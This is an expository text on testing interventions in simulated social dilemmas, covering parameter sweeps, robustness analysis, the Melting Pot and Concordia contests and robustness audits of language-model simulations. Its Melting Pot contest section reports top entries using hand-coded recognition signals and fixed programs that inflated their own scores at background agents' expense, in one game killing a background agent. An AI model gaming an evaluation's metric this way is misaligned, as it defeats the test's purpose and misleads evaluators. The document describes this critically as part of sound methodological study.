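A sweep reruns the same program, so any mistake in the code can affect every setting. For example, trying a hundred different payoffs in Teo's experiment would have repeated its treatment of unreadable answers a hundred times. Independent re-implementation, in which another team writes a new program from the published description, can expose such problems. Axelrod later recommended it as a check on programming errors, misdescribed models and faulty analysis.

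Galan and Izquierdo found that Axelrod's published description did not specify how the population returns to exactly 20 after selection, or what happens when all agents earn the same payoff. Such ties are common once the norm is established and nobody defects, and Galan and Izquierdo report that handling them differently can significantly alter the long-term results. Their program matched Axelrod's at 100 generations, so it probably captures his model well. But how often the norm survives in the long run may depend partly on how ties are handled, which he did not describe.

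Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tried to reproduce one simulation's results in another, and in *Aligning Simulation Models* they distinguished three standards of agreement. Numerical identity means that the two programs produce exactly the same numbers. Distributional equivalence means that their results are statistically indistinguishable. Relational equivalence means only that they show the same relationships, for instance that cooperation falls as groups grow.

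The right standard depends on the claim. Relational equivalence is enough to support "mediation raises payoffs", but not "mediation raises payoffs by 29%". Numerical identity is rarely possible for simulations with random events, and even less often for language-model agents whose replies vary between calls.

### Sampling a whole space of experiments

Researchers can extend the logic of a sweep from one simulation to a whole field. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) complain that social scientists usually test one hypothesis at a time, and that each team sets the other features of its experiment in its own way. When two results conflict, nobody can tell whether one is wrong or the conditions differed. A century of studies on whether groups outperform the same number of people working alone has produced conflicting answers like these.

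Their remedy, integrative experiment design, begins with a list of every feature that might matter. Each feature becomes a dimension, so every possible experiment is a point in one space. Researchers sample points across the space, either at random or with an algorithm that picks the most informative experiment to run next. They build a model that predicts results at untested points and check its predictions with new experiments. The 360-condition study of punishment followed this approach.

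Such sampling can show where an effect holds. One study reported that cues participants could not consciously see still influenced whether they favoured speed or accuracy. Baribault and colleagues later varied 16 features of the task at random in nearly 5,000 small experiments, and found an effect only where participants could see the cue. Other researchers tested people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles and found that loss aversion was strong for some kinds of pairs and weak for others.

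Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that a typical paper costs about $100,000 in labour and only $1,000 in data collection, and that one large study for $2 million could replace decades of separate papers that together cost tens of millions. These figures are guesses. The argument also applies to simulations, because setting up and analysing an experiment takes far more human effort than rerunning it.

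In one of the published commentaries on the proposal, Kellen and colleagues argued that testing hypotheses separately has worked well in memory research, and that conflicting results often come from conditions nobody has identified yet. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that even memory researchers struggle to combine their findings, and that failing to identify such conditions is exactly the problem.

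Baron objected that many experiments aim to show that an effect exists, not that it is general. Almaatouq and colleagues answered that human behaviour has so many interacting causes that almost any plausible effect exists somewhere, so showing that one exists adds little. Mandel went further, suggesting that this complexity might rule out generalisation altogether. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that, if so, sampling the space would at least reveal that limit.

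Several commentators doubted that anyone could choose the right dimensions. Olsson and Galesic warned that a list of dimensions drawn from past studies would leave out whatever those studies had overlooked. Primbs and colleagues warned that critics could dismiss any result by naming a missing feature. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that the list can change. If two experiments have the same values on every listed dimension but give systematically different results, a dimension must be missing, and researchers can look for it. They also welcomed a proposal that rival theorists should draw up the list together.

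That test for missing dimensions fails when the missing feature never varies. If every market in a sweep uses the same language model, repeated runs at one point will agree even if the choice of model matters. Experiments from different laboratories are more likely to reveal the missing feature, because their setups tend to differ in ways the laboratories haven't listed.

Other critics objected that random sampling produces combinations that never occur in reality. Almaatouq and colleagues agreed that researchers who want to predict present behaviour should sample realistic conditions, but pointed out that conditions change. For example, an artificial online music market from 2006 resembles ordinary music streaming more now than it did then. Designers of markets for AI agents have a similar reason to test arrangements that do not exist yet.

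Some commentators also thought a theory should identify mechanisms, and doubted that a machine-learning model fitted to thousands of experiments could do so. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that accurate prediction matters more than a sense of understanding, and accepted that the most accurate theories may be too complicated to make intuitive sense. Prediction may be enough for someone choosing an intervention for a setting inside the sampled space, but knowing why an intervention works is often the only guide outside it.

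### Chosen ranges and fixed rules

Whoever designs a sweep must choose each parameter's range and how often each value occurs. In the mediator example, all four markets were equally common. Suppose instead that a share p of markets have a slow mediator and, independently, the same share have fast spoilage.

| p | Average effect | Markets where the mediator does harm | First-order index of each factor | Total index of each factor |
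|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +9.7 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 50% | +2.5 | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | −14.3 | 81% | 47% | 53% |

The simulation is the same in every row, yet the mediator looks almost harmless in the top row and dangerous in the bottom one. A sweep cannot show which row describes the markets where someone wants to use the mediator. Choosing a row requires data about those markets, or a decision about which markets the claim should cover.

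A sweep also leaves the structure of the model unchanged. Ng and Shen could vary spoilage and the number of neighbours in their market, but no value of either would introduce money. The reruns of *CoopEval* and FRAIL with different numbers kept each game's basic rules. In Axelrod's model, researchers could have tried every mutation rate and every payoff without learning that the way agents reproduce also matters.

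Modellers can vary a model's structure in a sweep by programming several versions of a rule and treating the choice between them as another factor. Galan and Izquierdo did this with four ways of selecting the next generation. All four favour more successful agents, which was arguably all that Axelrod's theory required, but they gave substantially different results. Even this kind of sweep covers only the alternatives that the modellers thought of and programmed.

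### Can models that share an assumption test it?

Philosophers of science study these practices as robustness analysis. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes three kinds. A result has parameter robustness if it survives changes to the model's parameter values, structural robustness if it survives changes to the model's assumptions, and representational robustness if it survives a change of modelling technique, such as replacing equations with simulated individuals.

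In the 1960s, the biologist Richard Levins gave the best-known argument for such comparisons. Every model of a complex system contains false simplifications, but if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, that result probably does not come from any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. The philosopher Michael Weisberg added that modellers should identify the core that the models share, and then state, as a robust theorem, that this core produces the result, other things being equal.

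The standard example comes from ecology. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators:

- growth of prey = αx − βxy
- growth of predators = δxy − γy

Over time, the populations average γ/δ prey and α/β predators. With α = γ = 0.5 and β = δ = 0.01, there are 50 of each. A pesticide that kills both species at a rate of 0.1 lowers α to 0.4 and raises γ to 0.6, so the average number of prey rises to 60 and the average number of predators falls to 40. Later modellers let prey hide and limited how much each predator could eat, and Weisberg and Reisman also simulated individual animals. Prey still benefited from the poisoning, so the result seems to depend on what the models share, which is that predators live off prey and prey suffer from predators.

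The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robustness analysis helps modellers discover hypotheses but can't confirm them. Some false assumptions remain in every version of a model, so the result may depend on those. The versions are also seldom independent, because modellers choose alternatives from the same set of tools and work in the same framework. In *Robustness Redux* (2013), Odenbaugh puts part of the worry as a dilemma. The assumption that replaces a false one is either true, in which case the modeller could have used it from the start, or another idealisation, in which case the result may still depend on a false assumption.

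Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that no model is free of false assumptions, so demanding one would rule out learning from models. They treat confidence as a matter of degree. Economists get the same result about where firms cluster whether they assume that transport costs rise steadily with distance or that part of each shipment "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but in different ways, so the result probably depends on what they share, which is that shipping goods farther costs more. Kuorikoski and colleagues add that rival modellers have an incentive to show that a result is fragile, which should make the tests more varied.

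However, they accept much of the criticism. They agree that robustness can't replace empirical tests, and that it is useful only if the shared core is reasonably realistic. They also partly share the concern about common frameworks. If a whole field never questions a mistaken core assumption, robustness analysis won't reveal the mistake.

More recently, Lehtinen argues in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that deriving a result without a suspect assumption should make us more confident that the result depends on the assumptions the models share, but does not add to the direct evidence that it occurs in the world. The gain in confidence is negligible if everyone already expected the suspect assumption not to matter. Testing a thousand values of a parameter that nobody thought important may therefore add less confidence than changing one assumption that critics had doubted.

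For simulated economies, I think the critics are right about the assumptions that every run shares, and Kuorikoski and colleagues are right about the ones that vary. If mediation helped at every rate of spoilage in Ng and Shen's market, we could stop suspecting that the gain depended on the rate they chose. But every run would still use DeepSeek-V3 agents and include the advice to delegate. If either produced the gain, the gain would appear at every rate for that reason. Only runs with other models and without the advice could test this.

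A result that holds across many unrealistic models is also weak evidence about a real system. Houkes and colleagues give the example of a version of Schelling's checkerboard model in which residents can see beyond their immediate neighbours. A result that holds at every range of vision is evidence about actual cities only if at least one of these models describes them well enough.

Failures can be more useful, because they point to the assumption that matters. Galan and Izquierdo traced the different results of their four selection rules to noise. Axelrod's rule changes the population less from one generation to the next than the other three do, so vengefulness seldom drifts far enough for the norm to collapse. A researcher who wants to apply Axelrod's conclusion elsewhere now knows to check how quickly agents there change their behaviour when nobody is breaking the rules.

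## How should test environments be chosen and claims be limited?

A parameter sweep can't test rules that nobody programmed into the simulation. To make claims about social dilemmas in general, researchers therefore need several environments with different rules, and their conclusion will depend on which ones they choose. The environments should differ in features that could change the intervention's effect. Some should also be ones where the intervention could do harm, for instance because agents already cooperate fairly well.

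### Wording, parameters and structure

Environments can differ in how they describe the same game, in parameter values such as the size of a fine, and in structural rules such as who moves first or what agents can see.

GovSim's fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios use the same arithmetic, so they differ only in wording. If an intervention worked in all three, researchers could conclude that it doesn't depend on the fishing story, but not that it would work in dilemmas with other rules.

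Suppose the between-environment variance τ² is the sum of a part from structure (τ_s²), a part from parameter values (τ_p²) and a part from wording (τ_w²). Researchers test S structures, P parameter settings of each structure and W wordings of each setting. Leaving out chance variation between runs,

variance of the estimated mean effect = τ_s²/S + τ_p²/(SP) + τ_w²/(SPW)

In an invented example, the standard deviations are 12 points for structure, 8 for parameters and 4 for wording. The table shows four ways to choose twelve environments.

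| Twelve environments | Standard error of the mean effect |
|---|---|
| One structure, one setting, twelve wordings | 14.5 |
| One structure, twelve settings | 12.3 |
| Four structures, three settings of each | 6.5 |
| Twelve structures | 4.3 |

Wording may matter much more than this with language models, given how strongly a persona's format affected GPT-5.2. But even if wording and structure swapped standard deviations, twelve structures would still give a standard error of 4.3, compared with 9.6 for twelve wordings of one game. Each new structure comes with its own numbers and wording, so it tests all three sources of variation at once. However, researchers can't tell which of the three caused a change in the effect unless they hold the structure fixed and vary the numbers and wording.

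Earlier results suggest six structural dimensions to vary first:

| Dimension | Versions | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Agents decide together or in turn | Coalitions did best in bank runs, centralised agreements where loans fell due in turn |
| Information | Agents can or can't see what others know and do | Messages helped agents sharing a computing budget, but not agents who could already read shared patient notes |
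| Partner matching | Partners stay or change | Changing partners lowered scores by 16 to 36 points in *CoopEval* |
| Type of dilemma | Public good (agents pay to provide something) or commons (agents hold back from taking) | Guilt worked in Cleanup, envy in Harvest |
| Enforceability | Someone can or can't guarantee a promised action | Mediators can guarantee deliveries in a trade, but a fishery has none |
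| Heterogeneity | Agents are alike or mixed | One weak model was enough to ruin GPT-4-turbo's fishery |

Most of these comparisons changed several things at once, so they suggest which dimensions to test but can't show how much each one matters. A cleaner comparison changes one rule and keeps the rest. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes three versions of an orchard where apples stop growing back once agents strip a patch bare. In the first, anyone can reach every patch. In the second, the apples are in rooms that one agent can defend. In the third, it takes two agents to defend a room. Fines for overeating might help in the first orchard but be unnecessary in the second, where an agent can protect its own supply.

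### Melting Pot: new partners in a familiar game

These orchards belong to Melting Pot, a suite of tests for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its designers call the physical part of a game, including the map, the objects and the rules for how they move, the substrate. The agents under test are the focal population, and the unfamiliar agents they meet are the background population. A substrate combined with a background population is a scenario. A test has three steps:

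1. Researchers train a focal population in the substrate, for as long as they like and by any method.
2. The designers separately train background agents, which the focal agents never meet during training.
3. Focal and background agents play together without further learning. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

In resident mode, focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers, while in visitor mode they are the minority and have to fit in with other agents' habits. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the road. A third mode fills every place with copies of one agent to see what happens if everybody behaves the same way.

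The program draws each focal agent independently, which penalises a fixed division of labour. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, two of five agents did most of the cleaning in Cleanup. If a test drew five agents independently from that group, it would draw neither cleaner 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and the apples would stop growing. A population does better if each agent can clean when nobody else does.

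Melting Pot's designers vary partners largely because it takes less work than building new environments. Leibo and colleagues estimate that building one new test environment takes about as much work as making a new computer game. But each agent's behaviour is part of the other agents' environment, so new background agents create a new test without a new game. The first version had more than 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 250 scenarios in over 50 substrates.

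Agapiou and colleagues state that Melting Pot assumes agents already know the substrate, the game they are tested in. A high score therefore shows that agents can deal with strangers in a game they have practised, not that they would do well in a new one. Even this limited test can change a conclusion about cooperation. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained on the group's total reward, an obvious way to encourage cooperation, often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own rewards.

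### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when outside teams competed on these tests. The contest used four substrates: Clean Up (a version of Cleanup), a prisoner's dilemma among eight players, a harvest where agents disagree about which colour of berry to plant, and a game of claiming and defending territory. Teams developed their agents on 22 public scenarios. The organisers held back another 51, with different background agents or different numbers of focal agents.

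Of the 73 teams that entered the development phase, eight beat the best existing method on the public scenarios. Twenty-three teams reached the final, and eight of them beat that method on the 51 held-out scenarios, so some methods carried over to new partners.

The winning entry in this contest about generalisation, however, was four separate hand-written programs, one for each substrate, and could not have played a fifth game. In the territory game, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. Any neighbour that did not make the same moves had to be an outsider, so the agents treated it as an enemy. Another leading team programmed its agents to begin by painting only the middle walls around them and to recognise one another by this habit.

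Such signals raised the focal agents' score, often at the background agents' expense. The contest was meant to promote cooperation, but its score did not count how well the background agents did. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off, especially when the teams' own agents followed hand-written rules.

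Scores also varied widely between games, which the overall average did not show. The top two teams excelled in some games and did very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues tried to predict eight teams' scores from the game and four features of each scenario, such as whether the focal agents were visitors. Their predictions had a mean squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.042 for predicting each team's own average in every scenario. The test scenarios came from the same four games, so the smaller error applies only to familiar games.

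Even the held-out scenarios were not entirely new. For ten days before the final, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended. They recommend more varied scenarios, a ranking that takes each substrate into account, and several measures of welfare.

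### The Concordia contest

Many of the same organisers ran a successor contest in 2024 with language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a simulator in which agents write what they try to do and a "game master" decides what happens. The contest had five games:

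- fruit merchants haggle over prices;
- friends choose a pub;
- workers decide whether to strike;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

All 25 teams had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They could change only the program around it, such as its instructions, memory and calculations. The contest therefore compared ways of directing a fixed model, so it was closer to a test of interventions than the Melting Pot contest. But neither contest ran the same agents with and without a new rule.

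The organisers tested the agents in 14 held-out scenarios, which they created by changing the time and place of the story (wording), the number of players (one parameter) and the other agents (partners). The scenarios mostly kept the structure of the five games.

The average score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best). In one scenario the average was nearly 0.9. If the 14 scenarios are a sample of a wider set, that scenario alone implies a standard error of at least 0.03, so the published standard error can't include uncertainty about the choice of scenarios. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational" comparison agent.

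Several participants reported that their agents scored much lower in the final than during development. Smith and colleagues think the teams may have fitted their agents to the known scenarios. The final could also have been harder, since some of its scenarios included partners with no interest in cooperating. To separate these explanations, the organisers could have run an untuned agent on both sets of scenarios and compared its drop in score with the teams' drops.

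Before the contest began, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require, so they could not have chosen the labels to fit the results. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The scores come from Gemma 2, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so they are out of date as a measure of what language models can do.

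### How a set of environments can mislead

A team can test many environments and report only the ones where its intervention worked. Suppose the intervention helps in half of all environments and does harm in the rest. A team that tries eight has a 64% chance of finding at least four successes, and it can then report four successes and no failures. If it had tried only four environments, the chance of that result would have been 6%.

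Pre-registration makes it harder for a team to choose environments that favor its intervention. Before running anything, the team publishes its list of environments, its outcome measure, the number of runs and what will count as success. However, this protects simulations less well than experiments on people, because a team can privately run a simulation in an afternoon and then register the environments that gave favorable results. Having an outsider pick the environments after the team has fixed its intervention gives better protection.

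Averages can hide reversals, as they did for the two leading Melting Pot teams, so researchers should report the effect in every environment and point out the worst one. The worst estimate will usually look worse than the true effect, though. If the true effect is +10 in all 20 environments and each estimate has a standard error of 5, the lowest estimate will be about +1 on average. Rerunning the worst environment with new seeds shows whether it is really different.

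Researchers often build the environments that test their own interventions, which can bias the tests even if they don't intend it. People who have spent months thinking about mediation will tend to imagine games in which agents make deals, because those games gave them the idea. The two contests avoided part of this problem because the organisers wrote the scenarios and other people wrote the agents.

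A team without outside help can define a family of environments and sample from it. The six structural dimensions above, with two versions each, give 64 environments. The team could remove any combinations that make no sense, then pick 20 of the rest at random. The share of failures in that sample would estimate the failure rate across the family, and critics could see which dimensions the family leaves out. Random sampling can't guarantee, however, that the family is worth making claims about.

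Finally, researchers can unintentionally tune an intervention to the test set. Whenever they change something after seeing a test score, the test becomes part of development. The Melting Pot contest allowed such tuning on its 12 practice scenarios. It also let each team enter up to three sets of agents and counted the best. If all three are equally good, the highest score will on average be 0.85 standard errors too high. This matters little with 80 episodes per scenario, but a lot with one run per test.

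The remedy is a held-out set that researchers use once, after all changes have stopped. They also have to hold out the kind of thing that their claim covers:

| What researchers keep back | What a success supports |
|---|---|
| New wordings | The effect doesn't depend on the original text |
| New parameter values | It holds across that range of numbers |
| New partners | It holds with unfamiliar agents in the same game |
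| New structures | It holds in other games of the declared family |

The 51 scenarios of the 2023 contest belong in the third row of this classification. To make a claim about new games, a team would have had to hold out at least one whole substrate, and preferably several.

### Robustness audits for language-model simulations

Ye and colleagues have turned similar advice into a procedure for language-model simulations. It consists of TRAILS, a checklist of choices to vary, and an "audit card" for deciding what researchers can claim from the results.

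TRAILS separates changes in representation from changes in design. The five representation items cover how the same simulation reaches the model:

- the format of the text;
- the order and placement of instructions;
- the choice of words;
- the form in which agents see past events;
- the order of otherwise identical interactions.

The eight design items change the simulation itself. Four concern the individual agent: its language model, its persona and goals, how it reasons and updates its beliefs, and its memory. Two concern interaction: the rules for who acts and when, and the details of the intervention. The last two are the environment's structure and the size and mix of the population.

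The audit card has five steps. Researchers state their claim and what has to stay true for it to survive, such as the direction of an effect. They choose which items to vary and decide whether each is relevant to the claim. They register the alternatives and the criteria before seeing results. They report how much each change altered the outcome. Then they give one of four verdicts:

- **Robust:** the claim survived every change tested, with enough coverage and precision.
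- **Scope-limited:** it held only under some of the relevant conditions.
- **Implementation-sensitive:** a supposedly irrelevant choice, such as the format of a persona, substantially changed the conclusion.
- **Inconclusive:** the audit was too narrow or too imprecise to tell.

Ye and colleagues give the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the third verdict, because of the persona experiment.

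How researchers interpret a result depends on which conditions they consider relevant to the claim. Ye and colleagues treat the format of a persona as irrelevant, which is sensible if the claim is about people. But format is relevant to a claim about deployed AI agents, since different companies will write their agents' instructions differently. A drop in cooperation when the format changes would then limit the claim's scope instead of exposing an artefact. Researchers who decide what is relevant after seeing the results can choose the more favourable interpretation.

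The criterion for deciding whether a claim survives matters just as much. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation post and reply on a social network. The claim is that an echo chamber forms, meaning that agents interact mostly within their own opinion group. Ye and colleagues found in their earlier position paper that 46% of interactions stayed within a group in one type of network and 54% in two others. They took 50% as the dividing line and called the claim scope-limited. In their later paper, they call it inconclusive because the measured changes did not establish whether any condition crossed a specified threshold.

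The audits also report different results. Showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised a measure of like-minded interaction by 0.030 in the position paper, a significant change, but by only 0.001 in the later paper. Making agents active more often had no significant effect in the position paper but a clear effect of 0.068 in the later one. Both papers report 30 runs per condition. They used different statistical tests, but the choice of test doesn't affect the size of the measured difference. Something about the runs must have changed, so audits need replication as much as the results they check.

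For interventions, the procedure needs two additions. First, researchers have to run every variation with and without the intervention. Ye and colleagues measured how a change altered the level of cooperation, but a claim about an intervention concerns the difference it makes. New wording might raise cooperation by 20 points both with and without a mediator, which would leave the mediator's effect unchanged. Second, researchers have to vary choices in combination. Ye and colleagues changed one choice at a time, so they could miss combinations like the one in Gemini, where an instruction to cooperate helped or backfired depending on the size of the payoffs.

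### What an audit costs

The number of model calls an audit needs depends mostly on the simulation. Ye and colleagues used four language models and 30 runs per condition. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents takes only 20 calls per run. Ng and Shen's market had 18 agents and 200 rounds, so even with one call per agent per round, a run takes 3,600 calls.

Suppose a team audits mediation in that market with the same four models. It tests a baseline and 12 alternatives, each changing one of the other 12 items. Running each version 30 times per model, both with and without the mediator, takes 13 × 4 × 2 × 30 = 3,120 runs and more than 11 million calls. The team also has to write the alternatives and check that they preserve the meaning.

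In the position paper, Ye and colleagues answer the objection that audits cost too much by matching the audit to the claim. A study that only suggests a hypothesis needs to show that its result doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs checks on the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the measurements. A claim about a policy or intervention needs the most checking, because readers may take it as a forecast. If the budget is limited, researchers should start with the choices most closely tied to the proposed cause and try several alternatives for each. They should include several model families before writing about "LLM agents" in general, and list what they left untested.

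This is reasonable, but the claims that matter to market designers would still need the most testing. A team could use fewer runs by varying all 13 choices at once. It could draw 100 random combinations of the choices and run each once with the mediator and once without. This takes 200 runs, or 720,000 calls, about 6% of the full audit. It would estimate the average effect across many versions of the market and could reveal large interactions, but it would often miss the effect of a single choice unless that effect was large.

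### Rewriting "mediation sustains cooperation"

As it stands, this claim names no agents, rules or period, and it doesn't define cooperation. The available evidence supports narrower versions.

**One run of one environment.** Ng and Shen's results support this statement:

In one 200-round run of a market with eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents, honest agents earned 29% more utility with a mediator than without one, although the market had fewer trades. The agents' instructions recommended using the mediator.

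"Utility" replaces "cooperation" because the number of trades fell. On the audit card, any broader claim from this run would be inconclusive.

**Several environments that the researchers chose themselves.** *CoopEval* supports a wider statement about a different outcome:

Six language models played four small social dilemmas. They achieved 70% of the possible gain from cooperation when they could vote for a mediator, and 7% when they could not. The increase ranged from 44 percentage points in a public goods game to 73 in the prisoner's dilemma.

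The claim should not use "sustains," because agents under mediation made only one decision in each game. The range is more useful to a designer than the average because it shows that the benefit was much smaller in the three-player game.

**Held-out environments from a declared family.** The studies by Ng and Shen and by Tewolde and colleagues stop short of this level, so the results in this statement are invented:

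> A mediator raised welfare in 27 of 30 environments drawn at random from a family registered in advance. The agents came from four model families. Welfare rose by 12 points on average, and the 95% prediction interval for a new environment from the same family runs from −6 to 30. Welfare fell by up to 7 points in the other three environments, all of which had slow delegation.

The last sentence is based on three cases, so the researchers would need to test it by slowing down delegation in other environments. Until then, a company whose mediator takes several rounds to complete a trade would have good reason to try the mediator on a small scale first, which it could not have learned from the original three-word claim.
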